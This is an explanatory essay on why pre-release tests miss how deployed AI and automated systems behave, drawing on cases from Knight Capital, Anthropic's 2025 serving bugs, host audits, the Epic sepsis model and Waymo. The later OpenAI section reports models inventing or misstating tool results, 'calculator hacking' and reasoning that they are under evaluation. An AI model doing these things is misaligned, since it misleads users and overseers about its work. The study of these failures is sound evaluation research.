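In August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its servers was still running old code. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened.

Knight's order router, SMARS, ran on eight servers. It divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight wrote new code for it so that customers could take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that started on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on.

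Power Peg had become dangerous in the meantime. It relied on a running count of the shares traded to detect when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that count to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg.

Knight's technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, a few servers at a time, and one technician missed the eighth server. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

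On 1 August seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. Knight turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares, in 45 minutes. While trying to fix the problem, its staff removed the new code from the seven working servers, so Power Peg started on those too.

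The new code worked, so testing it further would not have helped. Comparing a hash of the program on each server would have exposed the mismatch in seconds. So would sending a small number of test orders through the live router. If the router spread orders evenly, there was a 95% chance that at least one of 23 orders would reach the eighth server.

Knight also had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such messages when they arrived. The company later paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under its market access rule.

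### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers reach them through Anthropic's own service, Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI, and the company aims to give the same quality on all of them. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes how three overlapping faults in the infrastructure that served the models made some answers worse in August and September 2025.

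A routing error appeared first. From 5 August, about 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers configured for a new context window of a million tokens. The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. A routine change to load balancing on 29 August sent more short requests to these servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers.

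The routing was "sticky", so a user's later messages tended to go to the same wrong server. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. Someone testing the model on Vertex AI would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

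A separate fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to its TPU servers. An optimisation meant to speed them up occasionally gave high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Users who wrote in English sometimes got Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of an answer, and some generated code had obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

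The compiler fault had a longer history. To choose the next token, the inference software lists tokens, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a threshold such as 99%, then picks one from the list at random. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. The software calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to 32 bits to make them run faster.

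A token can be lost when two operations use different numerical precision. In the 16-bit format Anthropic uses, 0.3 becomes roughly 0.3008. If one operation records 0.3008 as the highest probability, and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability but reads the same token's probability as the 32-bit value of 0.3, the second operation discards the most likely token.

Engineers added a workaround for a precision problem. In late August 2025 they rewrote the code to fix the underlying problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a different compiler bug. That bug affected a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones, but for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a processor handles together) it returned completely wrong results and could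 drop the most probable token.

In the hospital, a fault like this could be dangerous even if the model's weights were excellent. Suppose the model gives the correct dose a probability of 95%, a tenfold overdose 3% and everything else 2%. If the software drops the correct dose from the options, the overdose holds 3 of the remaining 5 percentage points, so the assistant recommends it 60% of the time.

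Anthropic confirmed that the compiler bug affected its Haiku 3.5 model and thinks it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Whether the bug appeared also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

The company's benchmarks, safety evaluations and trial releases to small groups of users did not catch these faults. The company gives several reasons. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it may still pass a test that marks the final answer. Privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, which made faults harder to reproduce. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints seemed contradictory. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, nobody immediately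 connected the rise with that day's load-balancing change.

Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working software from broken software, and said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a check for unexpected characters to its deployment process, replaced the approximate method of finding tokens with an exact one, and asked users to keep reporting problems. These changes are sensible, but they concern how the model is served. Another decline in quality, which the company reported in April 2026, came from the product layer.

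### Why the average hides a small fault

Anthropic says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A simple calculation shows how much noise matters. The company did not publish how much worse the misrouted answers were, so suppose that the model normally succeeds on 90% of test items and that this falls to 70% on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go there, the average success rate falls by

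0.008 × (90 − 70) = 0.16 percentage points

In a test of 1,000 independent items, the standard error is

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0095, or 0.95 points

The drop is about a sixth of the standard error, so nobody could distinguish it from chance. For it to equal two standard errors, the test would need 0.09 / 0.0008², or about 140,000 items. The number falls very quickly as the fault affects more of the requests in the test:

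| Share of test requests on the wrong servers | Fall in average success | Items for the fall to equal two standard errors |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0.8% | 0.16 points | about 140,000 |
| 16% | 3.2 points | about 350 |
| 100% | 20 points | about 9 |

Even 140,000 items might not be enough. If engineers investigate only when the score falls by at least two standard errors, a true fall of that size will trigger an investigation only about half the time. The calculation also assumes that they know the normal success rate exactly. If they estimated it from an earlier test of the same length, each test would need about 280,000 items.

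The last row of the table suggests a much better test, in which engineers send the same questions to each group of servers and compare the results. With 50 questions per group, they would expect 45 successes on the normal servers and 35 on the faulty ones. They need to know which groups exist, and someone also has to check where users' requests go. The test questions can't reveal a routing error, however many there are, if they all go directly to a correctly configured server.

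A fault that barely changes the average can still matter for safety. Suppose the assistant exceeds the dose limit once in 10,000 replies on the normal servers and once in 50 on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall rate is about 2.6 in 10,000. The hospital might have 30,000 test replies from the normal servers, none over the dose limit, to support a claimed maximum rate of 1 in 10,000, but the live service would exceed that rate.

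### Precision, batches and versions

Model hosts can also change behaviour deliberately, usually to save money. One way is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, 70 at 8 bits and 35 at 4 bits, so a quantized model needs fewer processors and often runs faster. However, quantization also rounds the weights. In a simple scheme where the largest weight in a group is 1, a weight of 0.300 becomes about 0.299 at 8 bits and 0.286 at 4 bits.

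These errors often have little effect on benchmark scores. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi et al., 2025) compared several open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with their 8-bit versions. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its 8-bit version 77.8%. On some other tests the quantized version did better. But the smaller Llama 3 8B's score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 20.4% to 15.2% when it was quantized. A good average score therefore doesn't show that the hospital's dosing answers are unaffected by quantization. The hospital could reasonably use a quantized model if its testers tested that same model.

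Rounding can also make results depend on how busy the service is, because a processor may add numbers in a different order when it handles more requests at once. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues gave one model the same prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. When they used software that added numbers in the same order however many requests it handled at once, all 1,000 answers were identical. Most such differences are harmless, but the system may add numbers in a different order for a tester who sends questions one at a time at night than for nurses who use it at a busy hour.

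Developers also update models without changing the name that customers use. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones had fallen from 84% to 51%. Critics pointed out that the later version might have become more inclined to answer "no" rather than worse at arithmetic, but either change could matter to someone who had tested the March version. Some developers offer dated versions that customers can keep using for a while. A dated version keeps the same name, but the hardware and software that run it may still change.

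Hosts of the same open-weight model also make different choices. In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) examined services for two such models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. Of the 36 services they could classify, ten used 4-bit weights, added their own system prompt or ignored the temperature the customer requested. The developer of the Qwen model applied a penalty to words that had already appeared in the answer. This may make ordinary prose less repetitive, but it could be unhelpful when an answer must state the same dose twice.

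### Auditing a service from its replies

Because hosts rarely publish all these choices, researchers have developed tests that need only the service's replies. The simplest is to ask the model what it is. Cai and colleagues found that models' answers often named their family or developer but were unreliable about their size or precision, and that a system prompt could make a model identify itself as another company's. Comparing replies word for word does not work either. At temperature zero, the replies of two models on commercial services never exactly matched those of local copies across 100 questions.

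Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare distributions of replies. The auditor asks both the service and a trusted copy of the model the same questions several times, then counts how many positions in each pair of replies contain the same character or token. If *S* is the average count, the test calculates

*D* = *S*(copy, copy) + *S*(service, service) − 2*S*(copy, service)

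If the service and the copy behave identically, *D* should be about zero. Suppose two replies from the copy match at 12 positions on average, two from the service at 14, and one from each source at only 10. *D* is then 12 + 14 − (2 × 10) = 6. To check whether chance could produce a value this large, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two groups many times and recalculate *D* each time.

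In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantized and watermarked models, with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions. It usually detected a small amount of further training, even when that training was on code and the test used text from Wikipedia.

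In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services, run by nine companies, that offered four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as legitimate, but 11 services still did not match the weights Meta had released, including all of Perplexity's. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as a different model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, did. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this and says the company did not see the results before publication.

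A host could recognise an audit that repeats the same questions and serve the genuine model only to the auditor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that is harder to spot because it sends each question once and uses ordinary user prompts. For each question, the auditor generates 100 replies on a trusted copy of the model, then uses that copy to score these and the service's reply by how unusual their tokens are. If the service runs the same model, its reply is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others. The ranks over 100 questions should then be spread evenly, and a statistical test checks whether they are.

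A host may substitute a different model only some of the time, so Zhu and colleagues averaged the test's power to detect substitution over rates from 0% to 100%. Average power was between 39% and 64% for 4-bit versions of three models, but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit versions, compared with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. The test was much better at detecting hidden prompts that told the model to ignore its safety rules, with average power of 86% or more.

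Gao and colleagues detected 8-bit models more easily than Zhu and colleagues did, which may be because the two studies used different models and sampling. Gao and colleagues used 250 replies of up to 50 tokens, sampled at a higher temperature, while Zhu and colleagues used 100 replies of at most 30 tokens. The hospital would have to measure a test's power on its own model and questions before treating a pass as good evidence.

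A detected difference can also be trivial. When Zhu and colleagues tried Gao and colleagues' method on a Mistral model served by Hugging Face, the method reported a difference every time. The service had been leaving out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position. With the space restored, the rate fell to 21%.

### Separating substitution from legitimate choices

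Mei and colleagues' test is meant to detect a host that has replaced the model, without falsely accusing an honest host that may use a different temperature, a repetition penalty or a default system prompt. It relies on the fact that these settings usually shift all the replies together, whereas a host that sends one request in ten to a cheaper model produces a few replies that stand out.

The auditor runs each reply through a trusted copy of the advertised model. At every token, the copy gives a surprisal, which is higher for less probable tokens, and an expected surprisal. The score for the reply is

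*z* = (total surprisal − expected total) / standard deviation

The auditor then finds the temperature at which the batch's scores balance around zero, and counts the replies that still score above 3. To set a limit, the auditor generates replies locally under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds a count that its batches exceed at most 5% of the time, and uses the highest of these counts as the limit. For 200 requests, the limit was between 5 and 8 replies, depending on the model and the type of request.

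On 26 services that appeared to be honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. The researchers then built test batches in which 10% of the replies came from a substitute. With 200 requests, the test detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 cases. When they calibrated versions of the two earlier tests to allow for the same legitimate choices, neither detected 10% substitution. The researchers adapted the earlier tests themselves, so an independent comparison would be useful, but the result shows that a sensitive test can miss substitutions when it has to tolerate many configurations.

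The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. With longer replies and the host's default settings, the test detected one deployment of that release no more than 7% of the time, even when the deployment supplied a quarter of 400 replies. Services with 4-bit weights almost always passed the test when the replies were short.

Mei and colleagues' audit tests whether a host is serving the model it advertises. A pass would not establish configuration consistency, which requires the service to use the settings that the hospital tested. A host could add a repetition penalty after the hospital's test without misrepresenting its model, and the audit would ignore the change by design. The stricter comparison in *Model Equality Testing* suits the hospital better, even though it flags more harmless changes.

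Each of these audits would probably miss a fault as rare as Anthropic's routing error in its first weeks. The error affected 0.8% of requests, so a batch of 200 would contain 1.6 misrouted requests on average, well below the limit of 5 to 8 unusual replies. The methods of Zhu and colleagues and of Mei and colleagues also need a copy of the weights, so outsiders cannot use them on closed models like Claude.

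### Hardware attestation

Another approach is to get evidence from the hardware about which software is running. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. When the program starts, the hardware can compute a hash of what it has loaded and sign it with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the hash covers the weights and the inference software, a customer can compare it with the hash of the version that the testers used. This is called attestation, and recent Nvidia graphics processors support it.

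Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed Llama 3 8B on one processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the protected version produced 943 tokens a second instead of 971, a loss of about 3%, which a busy host could probably accept. With a single request the loss was 15%. Cryptographic proofs, which would not require trust in the hardware, are far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 method that took 41 minutes to prove one prediction by a small image classifier.

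The main obstacle is that the host has to offer attestation. Customers also need a reliable source for the correct hashes. Cai and colleagues think this requires open-source inference software, which outsiders could build to check the hashes if the builds are reproducible. Customers then have to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the host. In October 2025, researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to extract attestation keys from Intel processors with inexpensive equipment and physical access to the server. Hosts have this access to their own servers, so attestation protects better against a careless host than against one determined to commit fraud.

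Attestation also verifies only what the machine loaded. If a compiler bug makes the software lose the most probable token at some batch sizes, the signature will be perfectly valid. The methods therefore suit different faults:

| Difference between test and service | Benchmark of 1,000 questions | Comparison of a few hundred replies | Attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights instead of 16-bit | Rarely detects it | Depends on the model and the test | Detects it if the hash covers the weights |
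| 0.8% of requests on wrongly configured servers | Almost never detects it | Almost never detects it | Detects it if the hash covers the settings and customers check the server behind every reply |
| Extra system prompt from the host | Detects it if scores change a lot | Often detects it | Detects it only if the hash covers the prompt |
| Compiler bug at some batch sizes | Detects it only if it is common and the test uses those sizes | Has the same limits | Does not detect it |

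### Checking a closed model against its own past

If the hospital's model is closed and the host offers no attestation, the hospital can still look for changes. Gao and colleagues point out that their test can compare a service with the same service at an earlier date. The hospital could collect ten replies to each of 25 questions in the week of its dosing test, then repeat the questions every day and compare the new replies with the first set.

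A daily test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 18 alarms a year on a service that never changed. A 1% rate would reduce that to three or four, but the test would miss more real changes. An alarm would show only that the earlier test might no longer apply, not that the assistant had become dangerous, and the hospital could respond by rerunning the dosing questions. The hospital would also need to keep the original replies, because comparing each day's replies only with the previous day's could miss a gradual change.

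The daily check should send its questions through the same account, platform and system prompt that the nurses use, and at the same times of day. During the incident at Anthropic, a hospital that used Anthropic's own service but ran its daily check through Vertex AI would almost certainly have missed the routing error.

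## When live inputs differ from test inputs

Suppose the hospital has confirmed that the wards use exactly the version its testers used, down to the type of processor. The assistant can still fail more often on the wards than in the test, because nurses may ask it different things. Statisticians call this difference in inputs distribution shift. It takes several forms, and evidence that rules out one may be irrelevant to another.

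### How inputs can change

The mildest difference is a change only in the mix of known cases. For example, questions about antibiotics might double in winter. If the testers kept separate results for each kind of question, they can reweight those results to match the new mix without running new tests.

Reweighting doesn't help with new kinds of case, because there are no test results to reweight. If the hospital opens a unit for premature babies, nurses will ask about patients who weigh less than a kilogram and clear many medicines slowly, and the test may not have included any questions like that.

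The correct answer can also change while the questions stay the same. Suppose the hospital lowers the syrup's limit from 10 to 7.5 mg per kilogram. A nurse asks about a 12 kg child in exactly the words a tester used, and the assistant again answers 120 mg, which is now a third over the limit. Monitoring the questions would not reveal this error, so someone has to mark the old test again using the new formulary.

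Finally, the assistant's own replies can change the inputs it receives later. If nurses get a dose even when they leave out a child's weight, they may stop typing it. If questions without a weight then rise from 5% to 20% of the total and the assistant still gets 2% of them wrong, its failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, even though the software hasn't changed. Replies can also affect later inputs within one conversation, because the model reads its own earlier replies. If it guesses a weight of 15 kg in the first reply, it may use that guess in all the others.

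### A small share of unfamiliar requests

Let *p* be the failure rate on the kinds of request the testers covered, *e* the share of live requests outside those kinds, and *q* the failure rate on that share. The live failure rate is

(1 − *e*)*p* + *eq*

Suppose the assistant fails on 1 familiar question in 10,000, and 1% of live questions are unfamiliar, of which it gets 5% wrong. The live rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0006, six times the tested rate. At 500 questions a day, the hospital should expect an excessive dose about every three days instead of every 20. Other values of *e* and *q* give these multiples of the tested rate:

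| Share of unfamiliar requests | 1% of them fail | 5% of them fail | 50% of them fail |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 6 |
| 1% | 2 | 6 | 51 |
| 5% | 6 | 26 | 251 |

More tests on familiar questions would barely help, because even if the assistant never failed on one, the live failure rate in the first example would still be 5 in 10,000.

To claim a live rate of at most 2 in 10,000, the hospital has to keep *eq* to about 1 in 10,000. If it knows nothing about *q*, it has to allow for the assistant failing every time, so *e* must be no more than 1 in 10,000. To show that with 95% confidence, the hospital would have to examine about 30,000 live questions and find none outside the tested kinds. But if it has good evidence that *q* is at most 5%, *e* can be as high as 0.2%, and about 1,500 live questions are enough. Even a fairly rough test of strange questions can therefore save a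 lot of work. Someone still has to decide which questions count as strange, and two pharmacists may disagree about, say, an unusual abbreviation.

The hospital could also have the assistant decline questions that look unfamiliar. If it declines 90% of unfamiliar questions, the live rate in the example falls from 6 to about 1.5 in 10,000. If it also wrongly declines 2% of ordinary questions, nurses lose about ten useful answers a day and have to phone the pharmacy instead.

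### Models that tie on the test

Two models can do equally well on a test but give different answers to unfamiliar inputs. Suppose one version of the assistant has learned to multiply a child's weight by the dose per kilogram, and another has learned the usual dose for each age. Both versions pass if every child in the test has a typical weight for their age. If a nurse then asks about a badly undernourished six-year-old who weighs 12 kg, the first version gives 120 mg and the second gives about 200 mg, the dose for a typical six-year-old.

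Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the test do not determine which of the two rules the model learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google (2020) trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random starting values. The standard deviation of their accuracy was about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test, but more than 2 points on pixelated versions of the same pictures. They also trained models to grade photographs of the retina. These models did about equally well on the standard test but differed more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

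Retraining the assistant could therefore replace the safe rule with the dangerous one without changing the test score. Testers can catch this by adding questions for which the two rules give different answers, such as ones about unusually light or heavy children. This works only for shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has few specialists to read screening photographs. In 2019, Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested a system that Google had developed to grade them, using 25,326 photographs from the national screening programme. The system found 97% of the cases that needed referral, while human graders found 74%. But the test included only photographs that were clear enough to grade.

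Emma Beede and colleagues then studied the system in 11 Thai clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, 2020). In the first six months, nurses put 1,838 photographs through the system, which rejected 21% as too poor to grade. Darkness widens patients' pupils and gives a clearer picture, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The study's rules required nurses to refer patients with rejected photographs to a specialist, often at another hospital on another day. Some nurses were frustrated at having to refer patients whose photographs they thought were readable, and some discouraged patients from taking part.

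Declining to grade a poor photograph is safer than guessing. A later study by Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), of 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, found that the system detected 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for retina specialists. So the earlier test had predicted the system's accuracy on clear photographs fairly well, but it couldn't have shown how many photographs would be unclear or how many patients would have to travel again.

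### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, which supplies record software to many US hospitals, offered those hospitals a model that estimates patients' risk of sepsis from their records. The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's own studies at three sites found AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

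In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, where its AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, the model identified 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, which covers two emergency departments in Houston, cites these two figures as a reason to test the model in more hospitals. The meta-analysis pooled three studies with a total cohort of 922,754 and found an AUC of 0.65. Almost all of the variation between the studies' results reflected real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a wider range of outside results, from 0.47 to 0.83.

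The share of alerts that are correct depends partly on how common sepsis is among the patients. About 6.6% of the stays in Michigan involved sepsis. With the same detection and false-alarm rates as in Michigan, about 4% of alerts would be correct on a ward where 2% of patients developed sepsis, and about a third on a ward where 20% did. A nurse on the first ward would reasonably think the model much worse.

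The two studies also defined sepsis differently. Epic relied partly on hospitals' billing codes, while Wong and colleagues used clinical criteria, so some patients who counted as cases in one study would not have counted in the other. The drop from Epic's figures to 0.63 therefore combines the effects of different patients and a different definition of sepsis, and nobody can separate the two from the published AUCs.

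The model's inputs also depended on doctors' earlier actions. They included medication data, so ordering antibiotics for suspected sepsis could raise a patient's score. Fahad Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model ranked patients no better than chance once they excluded predictions made after doctors had recognised the illness. A test that includes those later predictions can make the model look useful when its scores mostly reflect the doctors' own judgement. Successful alerts would make the model look worse, because if an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never develops sepsis, the log records a false alarm.

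Epic released a second version in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the first version used the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second is trained on each hospital's own patients and uses a newer clinical definition of sepsis. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 stays in four health systems and reports AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The new definition and a different kind of model may account for part of this large improvement. Results still varied widely between institutions, and the share of correct alerts remained low. The study recommends that every hospital validate the model locally.

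### Waymo and stopped school buses

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo taxi in Atlanta stopped for a school bus, then drove around its front and down its left side while children were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation the next month. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's vehicles drive about two million miles a week.

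Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo, lists 19 violations from the start of the school year to 20 November. Waymo's fleet would have driven about 26 million miles in 13 weeks, which makes the rate less than one violation per million miles. This rate is a poor measure of the danger to children because most of those miles involved no school bus. Violations per stopped bus would be more useful, but neither the regulator's opening document nor the district's letter gives the number of buses that the cars encountered.

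Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classed a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as being in the way, and made it drive on.

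The inputs had changed, but Waymo had also changed the system. The time of year may have made the problem worse. Few school buses run in July, so a summer driving record would contain little evidence about them, however many miles it covered.

Waymo's engineers wrote a fix, validated it and installed it across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Five of Austin's 19 violations came after a letter of 5 November in which, according to the district, Waymo said that updates were in place. Some of the cars involved in those five may still have had the old software, because the rollout took until the 17th. School Transportation News' *waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January.

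One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US accident investigators, describes a Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026, before any other vehicle did. The car then sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered no, and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

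Validating the November fix could show that a car no longer moved off to make way for a school bus. But Waymo also needed evidence about the remote workers' answers, another live input, to claim that the cars would stay stopped.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo completed the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo told Reuters that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period included the summer holiday, and a violation leads to a citation only if somebody records it.

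### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has tried to reduce guesswork about live inputs by testing with real user messages. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of messages that users sent to an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message, then have the unreleased model write a new reply. A grader model checks the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or invented tool results. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast for live use. An automated audit also looks for kinds that are not on the list. After release, the researchers apply the same grader to real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

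The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026, with identifying details removed. The sample included only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It left out business accounts, programs that call the models directly, and conversations with attached files. The forecast would therefore have used no conversations from a hospital assistant built on OpenAI's programming interface.

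The median error was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For a true rate of 10 in 100,000 replies, an error of that size means a forecast of 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. These are five of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
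|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21, and anyone relying on it would have thought the problem was nearly solved when it was getting worse. The method did better when the behaviour was new, in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found that an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed it before release. This was the only significant new misalignment that they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases, so the evidence is one success with a fairly common behaviour.

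### How much better the forecasts were

A decision about release may only require knowing whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test made from real prompts that had caused trouble before. When the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for Challenging Prompts.

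The simulation's 92% and Challenging Prompts' 54% are 12 and 7 of the same 13 cases, pooled over three releases. In three of the six cases that Challenging Prompts missed, all three involving extremism, it had found no failures in either model and so predicted no change. Without those three, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. Over all 27 cases, including those with smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. Finding no failures in either model is a real weakness in a test, and the simulation still does better without those cases, but the gap is smaller than 92% against 54%.

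A much simpler method is to forecast that each rate will stay the same as for the previous model. Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that simulation would be more accurate than this for GPT-5.4, but the results did not support it (*p* = 0.66). The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but some of its errors were large. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. These categories matter most, but nobody knows before release which ones they will be.

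The researchers registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The main analysis uses the April set. Registering the forecasts before seeing the results protects against fitting them to the outcome, but it is not quite the same as predicting a model's behaviour before release.

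To find the source of the errors, the team took real GPT-5.4 conversations and had GPT-5.4 generate the replies again. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from real traffic had to come from the simulation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the main problem was sampling replies through different software from the live service, and has since corrected this. If so, the worst errors came more from inconsistent configuration than from changes in what users asked.

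Agreement between forecast and outcome is also limited evidence, because the same grader produced both figures. If the grader never detects some kind of harmful reply, both figures will omit it and the forecast will still look accurate.

### Signs of a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, so the researchers also used GPT-5.2 to measure how closely the replayed conversations resembled tests. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations rather than real use. For each of six conventional evaluations or groups of evaluations, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%, often because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

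*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* also reports a search of the model's written reasoning. The model stated that it was undergoing an alignment evaluation in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of replayed ones, and 26.8% of a set of tests for scheming. It reasoned about oversight more generally in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.076% of replayed ones, and between 0.84% and 76% of the conventional evaluations. One commenter in an online discussion of the paper suggests that the rate is higher in real use than in replay because tool errors and other surprises make the model suspect a test.

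### Replaying the work of agents

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent, because it may need to read files, run programs or contact other services hundreds of times. Those files may have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

To forecast the behaviour of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's researchers had a second model imitate the tools in about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used GPT-5.4 for programming. The second model could see the original session, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool responses. It also had read-only access to network services.

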